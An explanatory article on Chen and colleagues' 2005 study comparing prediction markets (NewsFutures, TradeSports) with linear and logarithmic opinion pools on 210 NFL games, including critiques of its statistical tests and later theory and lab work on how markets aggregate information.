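# Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools: Yiling Chen's 2005 comparison on NFL games

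## What did the study compare, and how?

Information markets and opinion pools are two ways of turning many people's beliefs about a future event into one probability. In an information market, also called a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and observers read the price as a forecast. An opinion pool is a formula, often just an average, that combines the probabilities people state when asked. A market needs traders, some kind of stakes and, in many countries, a gambling license, whereas anyone with a list of forecasts can compute an average. So it matters whether the market price is the better forecast.

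By the early 2000s researchers had mostly compared market prices with opinion polls and individual experts, and the markets had done well. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005), in *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*, compared markets with opinion pools on 210 American football games from the National Football League (NFL). Yiling Chen was then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, and Chao-Hsien Chu and Tracy Mullen were Chen's thesis advisers. The fourth author, David Pennock, worked at Yahoo! Research Labs. They presented the paper in Vancouver in June 2005. Chapter 5 of Chen's December 2005 thesis, *Markets as an Information Aggregation Mechanism for Decision Support*, repeats the football study with small changes, and Chen credits a collaboration with Pennock in the summer of 2004 for that chapter.

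### Reading a price as a probability

If a contract pays 100 when New England beats Carolina and 0 otherwise, its expected payoff is 100 × P + 0 × (1 − P), or 100P, where P is the chance of a New England win. Traders will buy if they think the price is below that and sell if they think it is above, so the price should settle near the expected payoff. Dividing the price by 100 gives a probability, so a price of 65 means a 65% chance.

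This step needs an assumption about risk. A trader who would lose money elsewhere if New England won might pay more than 65 for the contract as insurance, and the price would then overstate the team's chances. Chen and colleagues assume either that exposure to risk is about equal for both outcomes or that the market has enough risk-neutral speculators (people who value a gamble only at its expected payoff) to trade such distortions away. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) lists more conditions, including common prior beliefs, plenty of trading and no fees.

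Even when traders are risk-neutral, the price need not equal their average belief. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) analyzed a market of risk-neutral traders who disagree and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Each trader bets the whole budget on whichever side seems underpriced, so someone who is mildly optimistic bets as much as someone who is certain. The price then equals the share of traders whose belief is above it. From a price of 0.65, one can infer only that 65% of traders put the chance higher than 0.65, and their mean belief could be anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.88.

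Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, treated this as the worst case. In their model, traders dislike risk and stake more the further the price is from their own belief. If traders have logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion in which a given percentage change in wealth always matters equally, the price equals the mean belief exactly. Under other forms, it is typically within a percentage point of the mean, provided beliefs are not too spread out. This model seems closer to how people bet on football, since few would stake a whole account on one game. Wolfers and Zitzewitz add that if wealth and beliefs are correlated, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth. The market would then be something like an opinion pool that weights each trader's opinion by their wealth.

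None of this affects the scoring, because one can divide a price by 100 and check it against results without knowing why the market reached that price.

### The two pooling formulas

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the stated probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i states, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean:

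p = k × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

The constant k rescales the result, because the geometric means for "wins" and "loses" do not add up to 1 by themselves.

Suppose three people give a team chances of winning of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99, with equal weight. The linear pool averages these to get 2.29 / 3, or about 0.76. The logarithmic pool uses geometric means, which are 0.746 for the chances of winning and 0.106 for the chances of losing (0.4, 0.3 and 0.01). It divides the first by the sum of the two, so the result is 0.746 / (0.746 + 0.106), or about 0.88.

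The gap comes from the 0.99. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that logarithmic pooling amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds, and on that scale the step from 0.9 to 0.99 is bigger than the step from 0.6 to 0.9. Which formula is correct depends on where the forecasts came from. The paper shows that averaging the probabilities is right when the forecasts describe alternative cases of which only one applies, and that the logarithmic pool is right when, for example, the forecasts all repeat the same evidence. Football fans who read the same injury reports but also have private information fit neither case neatly, so it was sensible to try both.

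The logarithmic pool breaks down when forecasts are 0 or 1. One forecast of 0 forces the pool to 0 however many people disagree, which *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the "veto effect". If one person states 0 and another states 1, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Chen and colleagues avoided these problems by changing every 0 to 0.01 and every 1 to 0.99. The size of the adjustment matters. Had they used 0.001, a forecast of 1 would have become 0.999. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 in the example above raises the logarithmic pool from 0.88 to 0.94 but hardly changes the linear pool.

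### The markets and the contest

The games ran from 28 September to 28 December 2003. Football suited the comparison because two online exchanges and a forecasting contest already covered the same games, and because close press coverage meant participants were likely to know something about the teams.

TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, used real money. Traders had to deposit at least $100 and paid a small fee on each trade. NewsFutures used play money. It gave new members 2,000 units, and they could later bid their virtual winnings on a few real prizes. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, who had compared the two exchanges earlier that season, counted about 100 traders per game on NewsFutures and an average of $7,530 in trades per contract on TradeSports (*Prediction Markets*, 2004).

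For each game, Chen and colleagues used the last trade before noon on game day, which was about an hour before kickoff for more than half of the games. Noon was also the contest deadline, so traders and contestants could use the same news. But some contestants may have entered their forecasts days earlier and never updated them, in which case those forecasts reflected older information than the last trade did.

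The stated opinions came from ProbabilityFootball, a free online contest that Brian Galebach ran. It had 1,966 entrants, whom the paper calls "self-identified experts", meaning that anyone could sign up. Not everyone forecast every game, but each game drew at least 960 forecasts.

### What the contest rewarded

Entrants stated the probability that a team would win, and for each game they earned

100 − 400 × (probability given to the losing team)²

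A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0. A forecast of 0.8 scores 84 points if the team wins and −156 if it loses. This quadratic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters can expect the most points when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 0.8 can expect 0.8 × 84 − 0.2 × 156 = 36 points by saying so. Saying 0.9 lowers the expected score to 32, and claiming certainty lowers it to 20.

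But according to Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the contest gave cash prizes to the top three players rather than paying by the point. Finishing in the top three of nearly 2,000 people takes luck as well as good judgment. Bolder forecasts make very good seasons more likely, and though they also make very bad seasons more likely, those carry no extra penalty. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), which Pennock also co-wrote, gives a simple example with one event and two rivals who believe its chance is 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the one who says 0.8 wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that person thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting a number above 0.9, the same person would win if the event does happen, which they think has an 80% chance.

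Over a whole season, the temptation should have been much weaker. Wolfers and Zitzewitz simulated entries that copied market prices with some noise added or subtracted, and found that a change of just one percentage point gave the best chance of a prize. Yet about 40% of players entered 0 or 1 in at least a tenth of their games, and they made up only 5% of those who finished in the top 5%. It is hard to tell whether they were being strategic or overconfident. Either way, the contest data contain many extreme numbers that are doubtful as sincere beliefs, and the logarithmic pool is the formula most sensitive to them.

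Chen and colleagues knew about the problem with prizes and suggested in a footnote that the ideal would be a lottery in which each player's chance of winning was proportional to their accumulated score. Witkowski and colleagues later showed that a slightly different lottery can make honest forecasting the best strategy. If a player's chance is their score divided by everyone's total, each point adds less to that chance when the favorite wins and everyone scores well, so players gain by shifting their forecasts toward the underdog. Witkowski and colleagues remove this distortion by basing each player's chance on the difference between their score and the average score of the others.

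### How they built the pools

The study used eight kinds of opinion pool, which differed in their formula (linear or logarithmic), their weights, and the number of people in them.

Weights were either equal or proportional to a player's accumulated score from earlier weeks. When any score was negative, Chen and colleagues first raised every score by the amount needed to bring the lowest to zero. Scores of 500, 100 and −300, for instance, would become 800, 400 and 0, giving weights of two thirds, one third and zero. In a large contest, a single very low score can make most of the weights nearly equal. A player who calls every game with complete certainty and is right half the time loses 100 points per game on average, so after 100 games the total is around −10,000. Adding 10,000 to everyone's score gives a strong player with 1,500 points only 15% more weight than a player with zero.

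For the smaller pools, they reselected the top n players by accumulated score each week, trying values of n from 1 to 960. In the first week, when there were no scores yet, they used everyone and weighted them equally.

Chen and colleagues left a player out of the pool for any game the player didn't forecast. The contest's own published average, which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had used, instead counted a missing forecast as 0.5. For example, if 960 people forecast 0.7 on average and the other 1,006 count as 0.5, the average falls to about 0.6.

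Chen and colleagues left out two other families of methods. In a Bayesian method, a decision maker starts with a prior probability that the team will win and treats each forecast as evidence. This requires a model of how likely each combination of forecasts would be if the team were going to win, and if it were going to lose. The researchers saw no reasonable way to choose such a model for so many games and players. The usual shortcut is to assume that the forecasts are independent of each other, given the result. With a prior of one half, the odds then multiply, so forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.99 combine to 0.997. That is far too high for people who watch the same broadcasts, because their forecasts are not independent.

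The authors couldn't use methods that rely on interaction because contest entrants only submitted numbers. In the Delphi technique, for example, experts see each other's judgments and revise their own over several rounds. The authors also cite earlier research in which simple formulas often did better than more complex ones.

### Four measures of accuracy

Chen and colleagues scored every market and pool forecast in four ways. Absolute error is the probability given to the team that lost, and squared error is the square of that number. The quadratic score is the formula the contest used. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the team that won. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

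| Forecast for a team | Result | Absolute error | Squared error | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | either | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | wins | 0.30 | 0.09 | 64 | −0.36 |
| 0.7 | loses | 0.70 | 0.49 | −96 | −1.20 |
| 0.99 | wins | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | loses | 0.99 | 0.98 | −292 | −4.61 |

These amount to three distinct measures, because the quadratic score is squared error on a different scale. In the thesis, Chen dropped squared error from the list.

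Absolute error also differs from the other measures in that it does not reward honest forecasts. If a team's true chance of winning is 0.7, a forecaster who always says 0.7 has an average absolute error of 0.42, while one who always says 1 averages 0.30. Under squared error, the forecaster who says 1 does worse, averaging 0.30 against 0.21. A method that produces forecasts close to 0 or 1 can therefore look good on absolute error and poor on the other measures, even though the games and forecasts are the same.

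## Which forecast better, the markets or the pools?

The markets did slightly better than the pools on most measures, but none of the differences in mean accuracy was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues first had to choose which of the many possible pools to compare with the markets.

### Who should be in the pool?

Chen and colleagues tracked the accuracy of each formula as they added players in order of past score, from the top player alone up to 960. The linear pool improved until it had about 200 players and then leveled off, so averaging everyone worked as well as picking the top performers.

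This is surprising because most entrants did badly. Dani, Madani and colleagues (2012) used data from the same contest in *An Empirical Comparison of Algorithms for Aggregating Expert Predictions* and reported a median final score of −437 for the 2003 season. Answering 50% for every game would have earned 0. Yet when they averaged the predictions of only the players who finished below zero, the average scored 2,697 points, which would have placed 78th among nearly 2,000 entrants. They explain that many of these players predicted well but gave extreme probabilities too often.

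Averaging helps with this fault. Suppose one person gives a team a 100% chance and another gives it 40%, for an average of 70%. If the team loses, the two people score −300 and 36, a mean of −132, while the average forecast scores −96. If the team wins, they score 100 and −44, a mean of 28, while the average forecast scores 64. The average forecast beats the mean of the two scores by 36 points either way. Under this quadratic score, the gain always equals 400 times the variance of the forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree a lot.

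Averaging even a few forecasts improves the score. Reeves and Pennock, in *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, averaged the forecasts of random groups of players from the contest's 2004 season. Groups of two had negative scores on average, but groups of three or more had positive ones. Only 5% of players did better than the average group of ten, and only 6 of 2,231 did better than the average of everyone's forecasts.

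The evidence for picking people by past score is more mixed than the 2005 paper suggests. Dani and colleagues averaged the forecasts of the 30 players with the best scores so far. Over the whole 2003 season this earned 3,731 points, against 3,298 for averaging everyone, but in 2004 it earned 2,986 against 3,371.

Weighting players by past score made little difference to either formula. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that this might be because they tried only one way of setting the weights. That method can give good and mediocre players nearly equal weight, so the result is weak evidence about weighting in general.

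### Why the logarithmic pool won on one measure only

The logarithmic pool of all entrants had a lower mean absolute error than the linear pool, but it did worse on squared error, quadratic score and logarithmic score because its forecasts were more extreme. In Chen and colleagues' game-by-game comparison, the logarithmic pool had the smaller error when the favorite won and the larger error when it lost.

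Suppose the linear pool gives a favorite a 0.7 chance of winning and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.8. The logarithmic pool's absolute error is 0.1 lower if the favorite wins and 0.1 higher if it doesn't, so its average error is lower whenever such favorites win more than half the time. Its squared error is 0.05 lower if the favorite wins (0.04 instead of 0.09) and 0.15 higher if it doesn't (0.64 instead of 0.49), so its average is lower only if such favorites win more than three quarters of the time. The pools' favorites won 69% of their games, which is often enough for bolder forecasts to do better on absolute error but not on squared error.

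Brehmer and Gneiting show in *Properization* (2018) that the forecast minimizing expected absolute error is always 0 or 1. The logarithmic pool's win on that measure is therefore no evidence that its probabilities were better.

Size also mattered more for the logarithmic pool. Beyond about 500 people, adding players made it worse on every measure except absolute error, because lower-ranked players more often gave probabilities of 0 or 1. Limiting it to the top 200 players raised its mean quadratic score from 10.0 to 12.4. The 12.4 may be slightly too high, since Chen and colleagues picked 200 after seeing how pools of different sizes had done on the same games.

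### The markets against the pools

These are the results for both markets and for the unweighted pools of all entrants:

| Method | Favorites that won (of 210) | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Mean quadratic score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures | 142 | 0.425 | 0.2114 | 15.4 | −0.614 |
| TradeSports | 137 | 0.428 | 0.2118 | 15.3 | −0.612 |
| Linear pool | 144 | 0.429 | 0.2174 | 13.1 | −0.626 |
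| Logarithmic pool | 144 | 0.402 | 0.2250 | 10.0 | −0.655 |

The pools picked slightly more winners, but the markets did better on all the proper scoring rules. NewsFutures led the linear pool by 2.4 points per game on the quadratic score. That lead is noticeable, if it is real. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would expect the same lead over someone whose forecasts were always off by about 8 percentage points.

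The logarithmic pool did best on medians. Its median quadratic score was 53.3, compared with 42.2 for NewsFutures, 37.0 for the linear pool and 36.0 for TradeSports, and its lead over the linear pool was at or near the usual threshold for significance on every measure. But medians favor bold forecasts even more than absolute error does. Favorites won about two thirds of the games, so the median score came from a game the favorite won and doesn't reflect how many points forecasts lost on upsets. Someone who gave the pools' favorite a 100% chance of winning every game would have had a median score of 100 and a mean of about −26.

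The median absolute error of 0.3639 that Chen and colleagues report for the linear pool looks like a misprint. It would put the pool ahead of both markets, and Chen repeats it in the thesis. But the pool's median squared error is 0.1576, which has a square root of 0.397, and its median quadratic and logarithmic scores also imply 0.397. The significance tests are consistent with 0.397 too. The gap of 0.02 between the two markets' medians has a confidence of 49%, while the larger gap that 0.3639 implies between TradeSports and the linear pool has a confidence of only 5%. If the median is corrected to 0.397, the linear pool falls between the two markets.

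### The 2004 study

A year earlier, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and Galebach had reached a different conclusion with the same markets and contest, using 208 games from 4 September to 8 December 2003. NewsFutures and TradeSports both averaged 12.4 points on the quadratic score, and the contest's published average earned 9.3. The lead was significant for NewsFutures (99.0% confidence) but fell just short of significance for TradeSports (91.8%).

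There was no sign that real money made a market more accurate. On NewsFutures, the play-money exchange, favorites had an average price of 65.6 and won 66.8% of the time. On TradeSports, where people bet real money, they had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of the time. Prices on the two exchanges differed by 3.4 points on average, so their similar accuracy does not simply mean that both sets of traders copied the same bookmakers.

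The researchers also entered both markets in the contest as if they were players. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th against 1,947 people. By the end of the season, they ranked 6th and 8th. The contest average ranked 39th.

The researchers suggest that real money and play money each have an advantage, and that the two may cancel out. Real money gives traders more reason to look for information, but people can be rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting. On a play-money exchange, traders get rich by forecasting well, so the biggest bets tend to come from people with good records. Some traders on NewsFutures, the play-money exchange, had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

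They add that football already gets a great deal of attention, so traders need little extra reason to learn about it. The tie between real-money and play-money markets might not hold for more obscure subjects, and the evidence outside sports is mixed. One comparison found real-money markets significantly more accurate on non-sports events, while *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) found no significant difference in forecasting the box-office results of nineteen films. Hypermind (2026) reported that its play-money market was about as accurate as the large real-money exchanges Polymarket and Kalshi, though Hypermind has an obvious interest in that result.

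Even for football, the evidence for a tie is not very precise. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used both prices to predict the winner, the best-fitting formula gave them almost equal weights, 0.50 and 0.51. They took this as a sign of equal accuracy, but the standard errors were above 0.7, so very different weights would have fit the data almost as well.

### Do missing forecasts explain the disagreement?

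Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to missing forecasts, which the contest's average counted as 0.5 and their own pools left out. Counting them as 0.5 can lower the average's score. If a team's true chance of winning is 0.7 and the missing forecasts pull the average from 0.7 to 0.6, the expected quadratic score falls from 16 to 12.

Season totals give this explanation some support. Dani and colleagues report 3,298 points for the simple average over the whole 2003 season, against 3,389 for NewsFutures and 3,359 for TradeSports. They left missing forecasts out of their accuracy tests and probably did the same for these totals. The season had 267 games including the playoffs, so NewsFutures led the simple average by only about 0.3 points per game.

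But these totals suggest that the choice of games matters a great deal. On the 210 games in the 2005 paper, NewsFutures beat the linear pool by about 500 points. If its lead over the whole season was only 91, the simple average must have outscored it by about 400 points on the other 57 games. That is a large gap for so few games, so the two papers may have computed the average differently. The 2004 and 2005 studies have only 162 games in common, so missing forecasts were not the only difference between them.

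The larger problem is that confidence in NewsFutures' lead fell from 99.0% in the 2004 study to 26.6% in the 2005 study, while the lead itself fell only from 3.1 points per game to 2.4. Losing about a quarter of the lead should not have reduced confidence that much.

Missing contest forecasts can't affect market prices, so comparing the two markets with each other helps isolate the cause of the drop in confidence. In the 2004 study, the markets' mean absolute errors differed by 0.003, with a confidence of 62.3%. In the 2005 study, they differed by 0.0022, with a confidence of 8.9%. Confidence fell in this comparison too, which suggests that the statistical test caused the drop.

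### Paired and unpaired tests

Both studies used a randomization test, which reshuffles two methods' forecasts thousands of times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. The "confidence" is the share of reshuffles that gave a smaller gap than the actual gap, and 95% is the usual threshold for significance.

There are two ways to reshuffle the forecasts. For each game, a paired test randomly either swaps the two methods' forecasts or leaves them as they are. An unpaired test combines all the forecasts and randomly divides them between the two methods, ignoring which game each belongs to.

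The choice between a paired and an unpaired test matters because most of the variation in scores comes from the results of the games. Suppose one method gives a team a 0.70 chance of winning and another gives it 0.65. If the team wins, they score 64 and 51. If it loses, they score −96 and −69. Each method's score changes by at least 120 points depending on the result, but the difference between them changes by only 40, from a 13-point lead for the first method to a 27-point deficit. A paired test uses only that difference, while an unpaired test includes the full variation from game results as noise.

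Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, derive the standard error of the difference between two methods' average scores. This error depends on how far apart the methods' forecasts are in each game, so even a small difference in average scores can be meaningful if the methods nearly always agree. An unpaired test doesn't account for how closely the forecasts agree.

The studies seem to have reshuffled the forecasts differently in their tests. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues write that they swapped the two markets' predictions. Chen and colleagues also describe swapping, but in their worked example they shuffle the forecasts and randomly label half of them as NewsFutures, which would make the test unpaired.

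The published numbers point the same way. Neither paper includes the following calculations, which are approximate because they rely on published averages and standard errors:

- **The 2005 study.** The standard errors of the mean quadratic scores were 4.6 points for NewsFutures and 4.8 for the linear pool. In an unpaired test these combine to about 6.7, so a lead of 2.4 points should get a confidence of about 28%. Chen and colleagues report 26.6%. For the two markets' absolute errors, the same method gives about 10%, and they report 8.9%.
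- **The 2004 study.** The two markets' prices differed by 3.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. From these figures, a paired test of the 0.003 gap in absolute error should give a confidence of about 67%, and an unpaired test about 15%. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues report 62.3%.

So the 2004 test was almost certainly paired, and the 2005 test almost certainly was not.

The 2005 confidence figures are also inconsistent. The quadratic score is squared error on a different scale, so the two should give practically the same confidence. But for NewsFutures against the linear pool, Chen and colleagues report 17.9% on squared error and 26.6% on the quadratic score. With 10,000 reshuffles, chance should produce differences of only around half a percentage point, so at least one of the calculations must contain another error. In the 2004 study, both figures were 99.0%.

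### How much does "not significant" mean here?

With a combined standard error of 6.7 points, NewsFutures would have needed a lead of about 13 points per game over a pool to reach 95% confidence. It averaged only 15.4 points, so even a pool that averaged 3, barely better than answering 50% for every game, could have been reported as "not significantly different" from the market. The test had almost no chance of detecting the size of difference one would expect between two sensible methods.

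A paired test might have given a different answer. The 99.0% confidence in the 2004 study implies a standard error of about 1.2 points for NewsFutures' lead over the contest average. If the error was similar in the 2005 study, the lead of 2.4 points would have about 95% confidence, right on the threshold. The same reasoning gives TradeSports about 80%. These are rough guesses, because leaving out the missing forecasts changed the linear pool and may have moved it closer to the market prices or further from them.

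The 2005 result is therefore weak evidence that markets and pools are equally accurate, since it is also compatible with a modest lead for the markets. Larger samples would help, and *Prediction Without Markets* later examined football markets over more games. Settling the question for the 2003 season would require a paired test on the original forecasts for each of the 210 games, because the published averages are not enough.

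## How does what traders know reach the price?

In the price models of Manski and of Wolfers and Zitzewitz, traders do not change their beliefs when the price moves, so the price is in effect a kind of opinion pool. A market might beat a pool if traders also learned from the price, because each could use evidence that others hold. Chen studied this question during the same years as the football study, first in theory and then in the laboratory.

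*An in-depth analysis of information markets with aggregate uncertainty* (Chen, Mullen and Chu, 2006) extends a model from *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow, Pennock and colleagues, 2005).

### Trading in rounds

In both models, each trader holds one yes-or-no clue, and everyone trades a contract that pays $1 or nothing. In each round, every trader offers one unit for sale and bids some money to buy units. The price is the average bid, and it is all that traders learn about each other. Traders who bid above the price end up with more than one unit, and those who bid below it end up with less. The rounds repeat until the price stops changing.

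Feigenbaum and colleagues give an example in which two traders each hold a clue that is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and a contract pays $1 if at least one clue is "yes". When one trader has a "no" and the other a "yes", the trader with the "no" bids $0.50, since the other clue could go either way, and the trader with the "yes" bids $1. The price is $0.75, the average of the two bids. The trader with the "no" can work out from this price that the other bid $1, and so bids $1 in the next round.

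Feigenbaum and colleagues assume a forced sale because, in theory, rational and risk-neutral people who differ only in what they know would never trade with each other. They prove that the price always reaches the true value, whatever the prior probabilities, if the payoff is a "weighted threshold function". This means that each clue can be given a weight so that the contract pays exactly when the weights of the "yes" clues add up to 1 or more. For any other yes-or-no contract, the price fails to reach the true value under some prior probabilities.

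In that model, all the clues together settle the answer, but the result of a football game would still be in doubt even if fans shared everything they knew. Chen, Mullen and Chu call this aggregate uncertainty, and they model it with clues that are only probably right. The best available forecast is then the direct communications equilibrium, the price that would result if all traders told each other what they knew.

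Suppose a team is equally likely to win or lose, and two traders each have a clue that is right 80% of the time. Both clues point to a win, so each trader alone would put the chance at 0.8. The probability that both clues point to a win is 0.64 if the team is going to win and 0.04 if it isn't, so a forecast using both clues is 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94. The market reaches this forecast in two rounds. Both traders first bid 0.80, and each infers from the price of 0.80 that the other's clue agrees with their own, because otherwise the price would have been 0.50. Both then bid 0.94. A linear or logarithmic pool of their original forecasts would give 0.8.

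Chen and colleagues show that traders always reach a consensus within n rounds, where n is the number of traders. In a given round, each trader's bid can take only two values, depending on that trader's clue, so each price gives everyone one linear equation about the n unknown clues. If traders learn anything new from a price, its equation is independent of the earlier ones, and n independent equations are enough to work out every clue. Once traders learn nothing new from a price, they have no reason to change their bids, and an older theorem by McKelvey and Page implies that they all expect the same payoff. The limit of n rounds depends on the price being a plain average, but traders also reach a consensus under some other trading rules.

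### Agreeing on an uninformative price

Consensus doesn't guarantee the best forecast. In the thesis, Chen gives an example with two hidden variables, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. The contract pays $1 if the variables match. Each of two traders gets a clue that is 1 with probability 0.9 if both variables are 1, 0.1 if both are 0, and 0.5 if they differ.

Suppose both variables are 1 and both clues read 1. A clue of 1 makes "both are 1" more likely and "both are 0" less likely by the same amount, so the chance of a match stays at 0.5. Each trader bids 0.50, as they would have with a clue of 0, so no one can infer the clues from the price, and the market stops there after one round. If the traders had shared their clues, they would have seen two 1s, which has a probability of 0.41 if the variables match and 0.25 if they differ. That would have raised their forecast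 of a match to 0.62. An opinion pool would do no better here, because both people would state 0.5.

A small change fixes the problem. If a clue of 1 has a probability of only 0.1 in one of the two mismatched cases, a trader with a 1 bids 0.625 and a trader with a 0 bids about 0.42. The first price then reveals the clues, so both traders bid 0.76, the best available forecast, in the second round.

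The thesis wrongly describes the matching contract as a weighted threshold function. The 2006 article corrects this and adds a counterexample with a real threshold contract, which pays only if both variables are 1. The guarantee that Feigenbaum and colleagues proved therefore fails once there is aggregate uncertainty. In this second example, though, the market price stays at 0.25, close to the forecast of between 0.23 and 0.27 that pooling the clues would have produced.

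In the model, these failures happen only when the probabilities make the two possible bids exactly equal. Even a tiny difference between the bids would prevent the failure, because everyone knows the probabilities, knows how everyone else bids and can calculate without error. Real traders could easily miss a much larger difference.

### Three assumptions about traders

*Theoretical Investigation of Prediction Markets with Aggregate Uncertainty*, a 2004 conference paper by Chen, Mullen and Chu, claimed that the market reaches the best forecast if the clues are equally reliable and independent of each other given the true state. In the thesis's counterexample, the clues meet both conditions, but the market doesn't reach the best forecast. The 2004 proof wrongly assumed that if no single clue gives any information about the payoff, the clues together don't either.

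Chen, Chu and Mullen, in *Predicting Uncertain Outcomes Using Information Markets*, added the missing condition in 2006: a trader must expect a different payoff with a clue of 1 than with a clue of 0. The first price then shows how many traders hold each clue. Since the clues are equally reliable, this count is all anyone needs, and everyone makes the best forecast in the second round. The paper covers three types of trader, two of which need a further condition:

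| Assumed type | How they bid | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | The payoff they expect, given what they know | None |
| Fully rational | Whatever maximizes their expected gain in the current round, allowing for others doing the same | An equilibrium exists in every round |
| Boundedly rational | Whatever maximizes their expected gain, in the belief that everyone else bids truthfully | Their best bid is above zero |

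The three trader types are assumptions that make the theorems possible, and nobody had observed traders behaving in these ways. All three leave out people who bid falsely in one round to mislead others and profit later. Feigenbaum and colleagues write that "it's hard to say" whether rational people would bid truthfully. They defend the assumption by arguing that one person's bid barely moves the price in a large market, so complicated tactics gain little.

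Later theory depends less on this assumption. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012), which Chen co-wrote, uses a condition called separability, under which traders agree on a contract's value only when that value reflects everything they know between them. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) credits Ostrovsky's 2012 work with showing that separability determines whether a market pools its traders' information. According to *Designing Informative Securities*, this holds for traders who think only about the current round and for strategic traders in equilibrium, although an equilibrium may not exist. So the design of the contract may matter more than whether people bid truthfully.

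### The laboratory test

Earlier experiments had suggested that the choice of contracts affects whether traders pool their information. According to *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), Plott and Sunder found in 1988 that human traders did so in some settings, such as when they could trade contracts covering every outcome, but not in others. Chen and Kwasnica compared two contracts under the trading rules of the Feigenbaum model in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*.

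The experiment consisted of 11 sessions at Penn State, each with five students and eight trading periods. At the start of each period, every student privately received a clue, either "G" or "B" with equal probability. The contract was worth either 150 or 50 experimental dollars. In five sessions it was worth 150 if most of the clues were G (the majority contract), and in the other six it was worth 150 if the number of G clues was odd (the parity contract). Students could bid between 50 and 150, for up to ten rounds. Since 80 experimental dollars were worth one US dollar, the contract's two possible values differed by $1.25.

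The five clues together determined the contract's value, so the experiment tested the model of Feigenbaum and colleagues. Chen's own version with aggregate uncertainty remained untested.

The majority contract is a weighted threshold function, with a weight of one third on each clue. If a student has a G, G has a majority when at least two of the other four students also have one. The probability of this is 11/16, so the truthful bid is 50 + 100 × 11/16 = 118.75. If a student has a B, at least three of the other four must have a G, which has a probability of 5/16, so the truthful bid is 81.25. If three students have a G, the price is (3 × 118.75 + 2 × 81.25) / 5 = 103.75. If two do, it is 96.25. Everyone can work out the number of G clues from the first-round price and bid 150 or 50 in the next round.

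No set of weights works for parity. If one G is enough for the contract to pay, two are also enough, but under parity two should not pay. Whatever clue a student holds, the number of G clues among the other four is equally likely to be odd or even, so every truthful bid is 100 and the students learn nothing from the price.

The majority market leaves very little room for mistakes. If one student with a G clue bids 81.25 instead of 118.75, the price falls by 7.5, so three G clues produce the same price as two. There were two or three G clues in 34 of the 40 majority periods.

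Chen and Kwasnica compared actual prices with three models. In the first, everyone bids as if they knew all the clues. In the second, traders use only their own clue and never learn from the price, while in the third, the Feigenbaum model, they start from their own clue and then learn from the price. They rejected all three models in every session. But they tested whether the average absolute gap between actual and predicted prices was zero, and any noise makes that average positive, so a nearly correct model would also have failed.

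The comparison between the two contracts is more informative:

| | Majority (40 periods) | Parity (48 periods) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price error across sessions | 41 | 52 |
| First price within 25 of the true value | 15% | 8.3% |
| Final price within 25 of the true value | 42.5% | 10.4% |
| Final price on the wrong side of 100 | 35% | 50% |

A price that never moved from 100 would have an error of 50. The majority markets had a smaller error than that, and they also did significantly better than the parity markets (p = 0.028, in a one-sided test that compared whole sessions). So the contract's design mattered in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker than predicted, since in theory every majority price should have been exactly right by the second round. Trading also didn't reduce the number of majority markets that pointed the wrong way, which was 13 after the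 first round and 14 at the end.

### How the students bid

In majority markets, 13 of the 200 first bids were within 3.75 of the truthful value, compared with about 15 expected if bids were picked at random between 50 and 150. In parity markets, 37 of 240 first bids were exactly 100.

First bids were more often below 100 than above it, by 62% to 22.5% in parity markets and 49% to 28% in majority markets. The clues still had some influence in majority markets. Excluding bids of exactly 100, about half of the students with a G clue in those markets bid below 100, compared with about three quarters of those with a B clue. In parity markets, about three quarters bid below 100 whichever clue they had.

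Chen and Kwasnica offer two explanations for the low bids. The first is strategy, since buyers might bid low to bring the price down and sellers might do so to sell more. This doesn't fit the trading rule very well, at least within a single round. A risk-neutral student who values the contract at 100 and expects the other four bids to average 80 would gain most by bidding about 127, because a higher bid buys more of the underpriced contract. Bidding low could be profitable over several rounds if it led others to lower their bids too. The second explanation is risk aversion, since a lower bid leaves a student with less of a risky contract. This fits the direction of the bias better, although students would have to be quite cautious to care much about $1.25.

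After the first round, students tended to move their bids towards the last price. For each student, Chen and Kwasnica correlated the change in bid with the gap between the last price and the student's last bid. All 55 correlations were positive, and 45 were above 0.5. They take this as a sign of learning, but the evidence is weak. If all five students had picked new bids at random each round, the correlation would still have been about 0.6, because an unusually low bid tends to be followed by a higher one.

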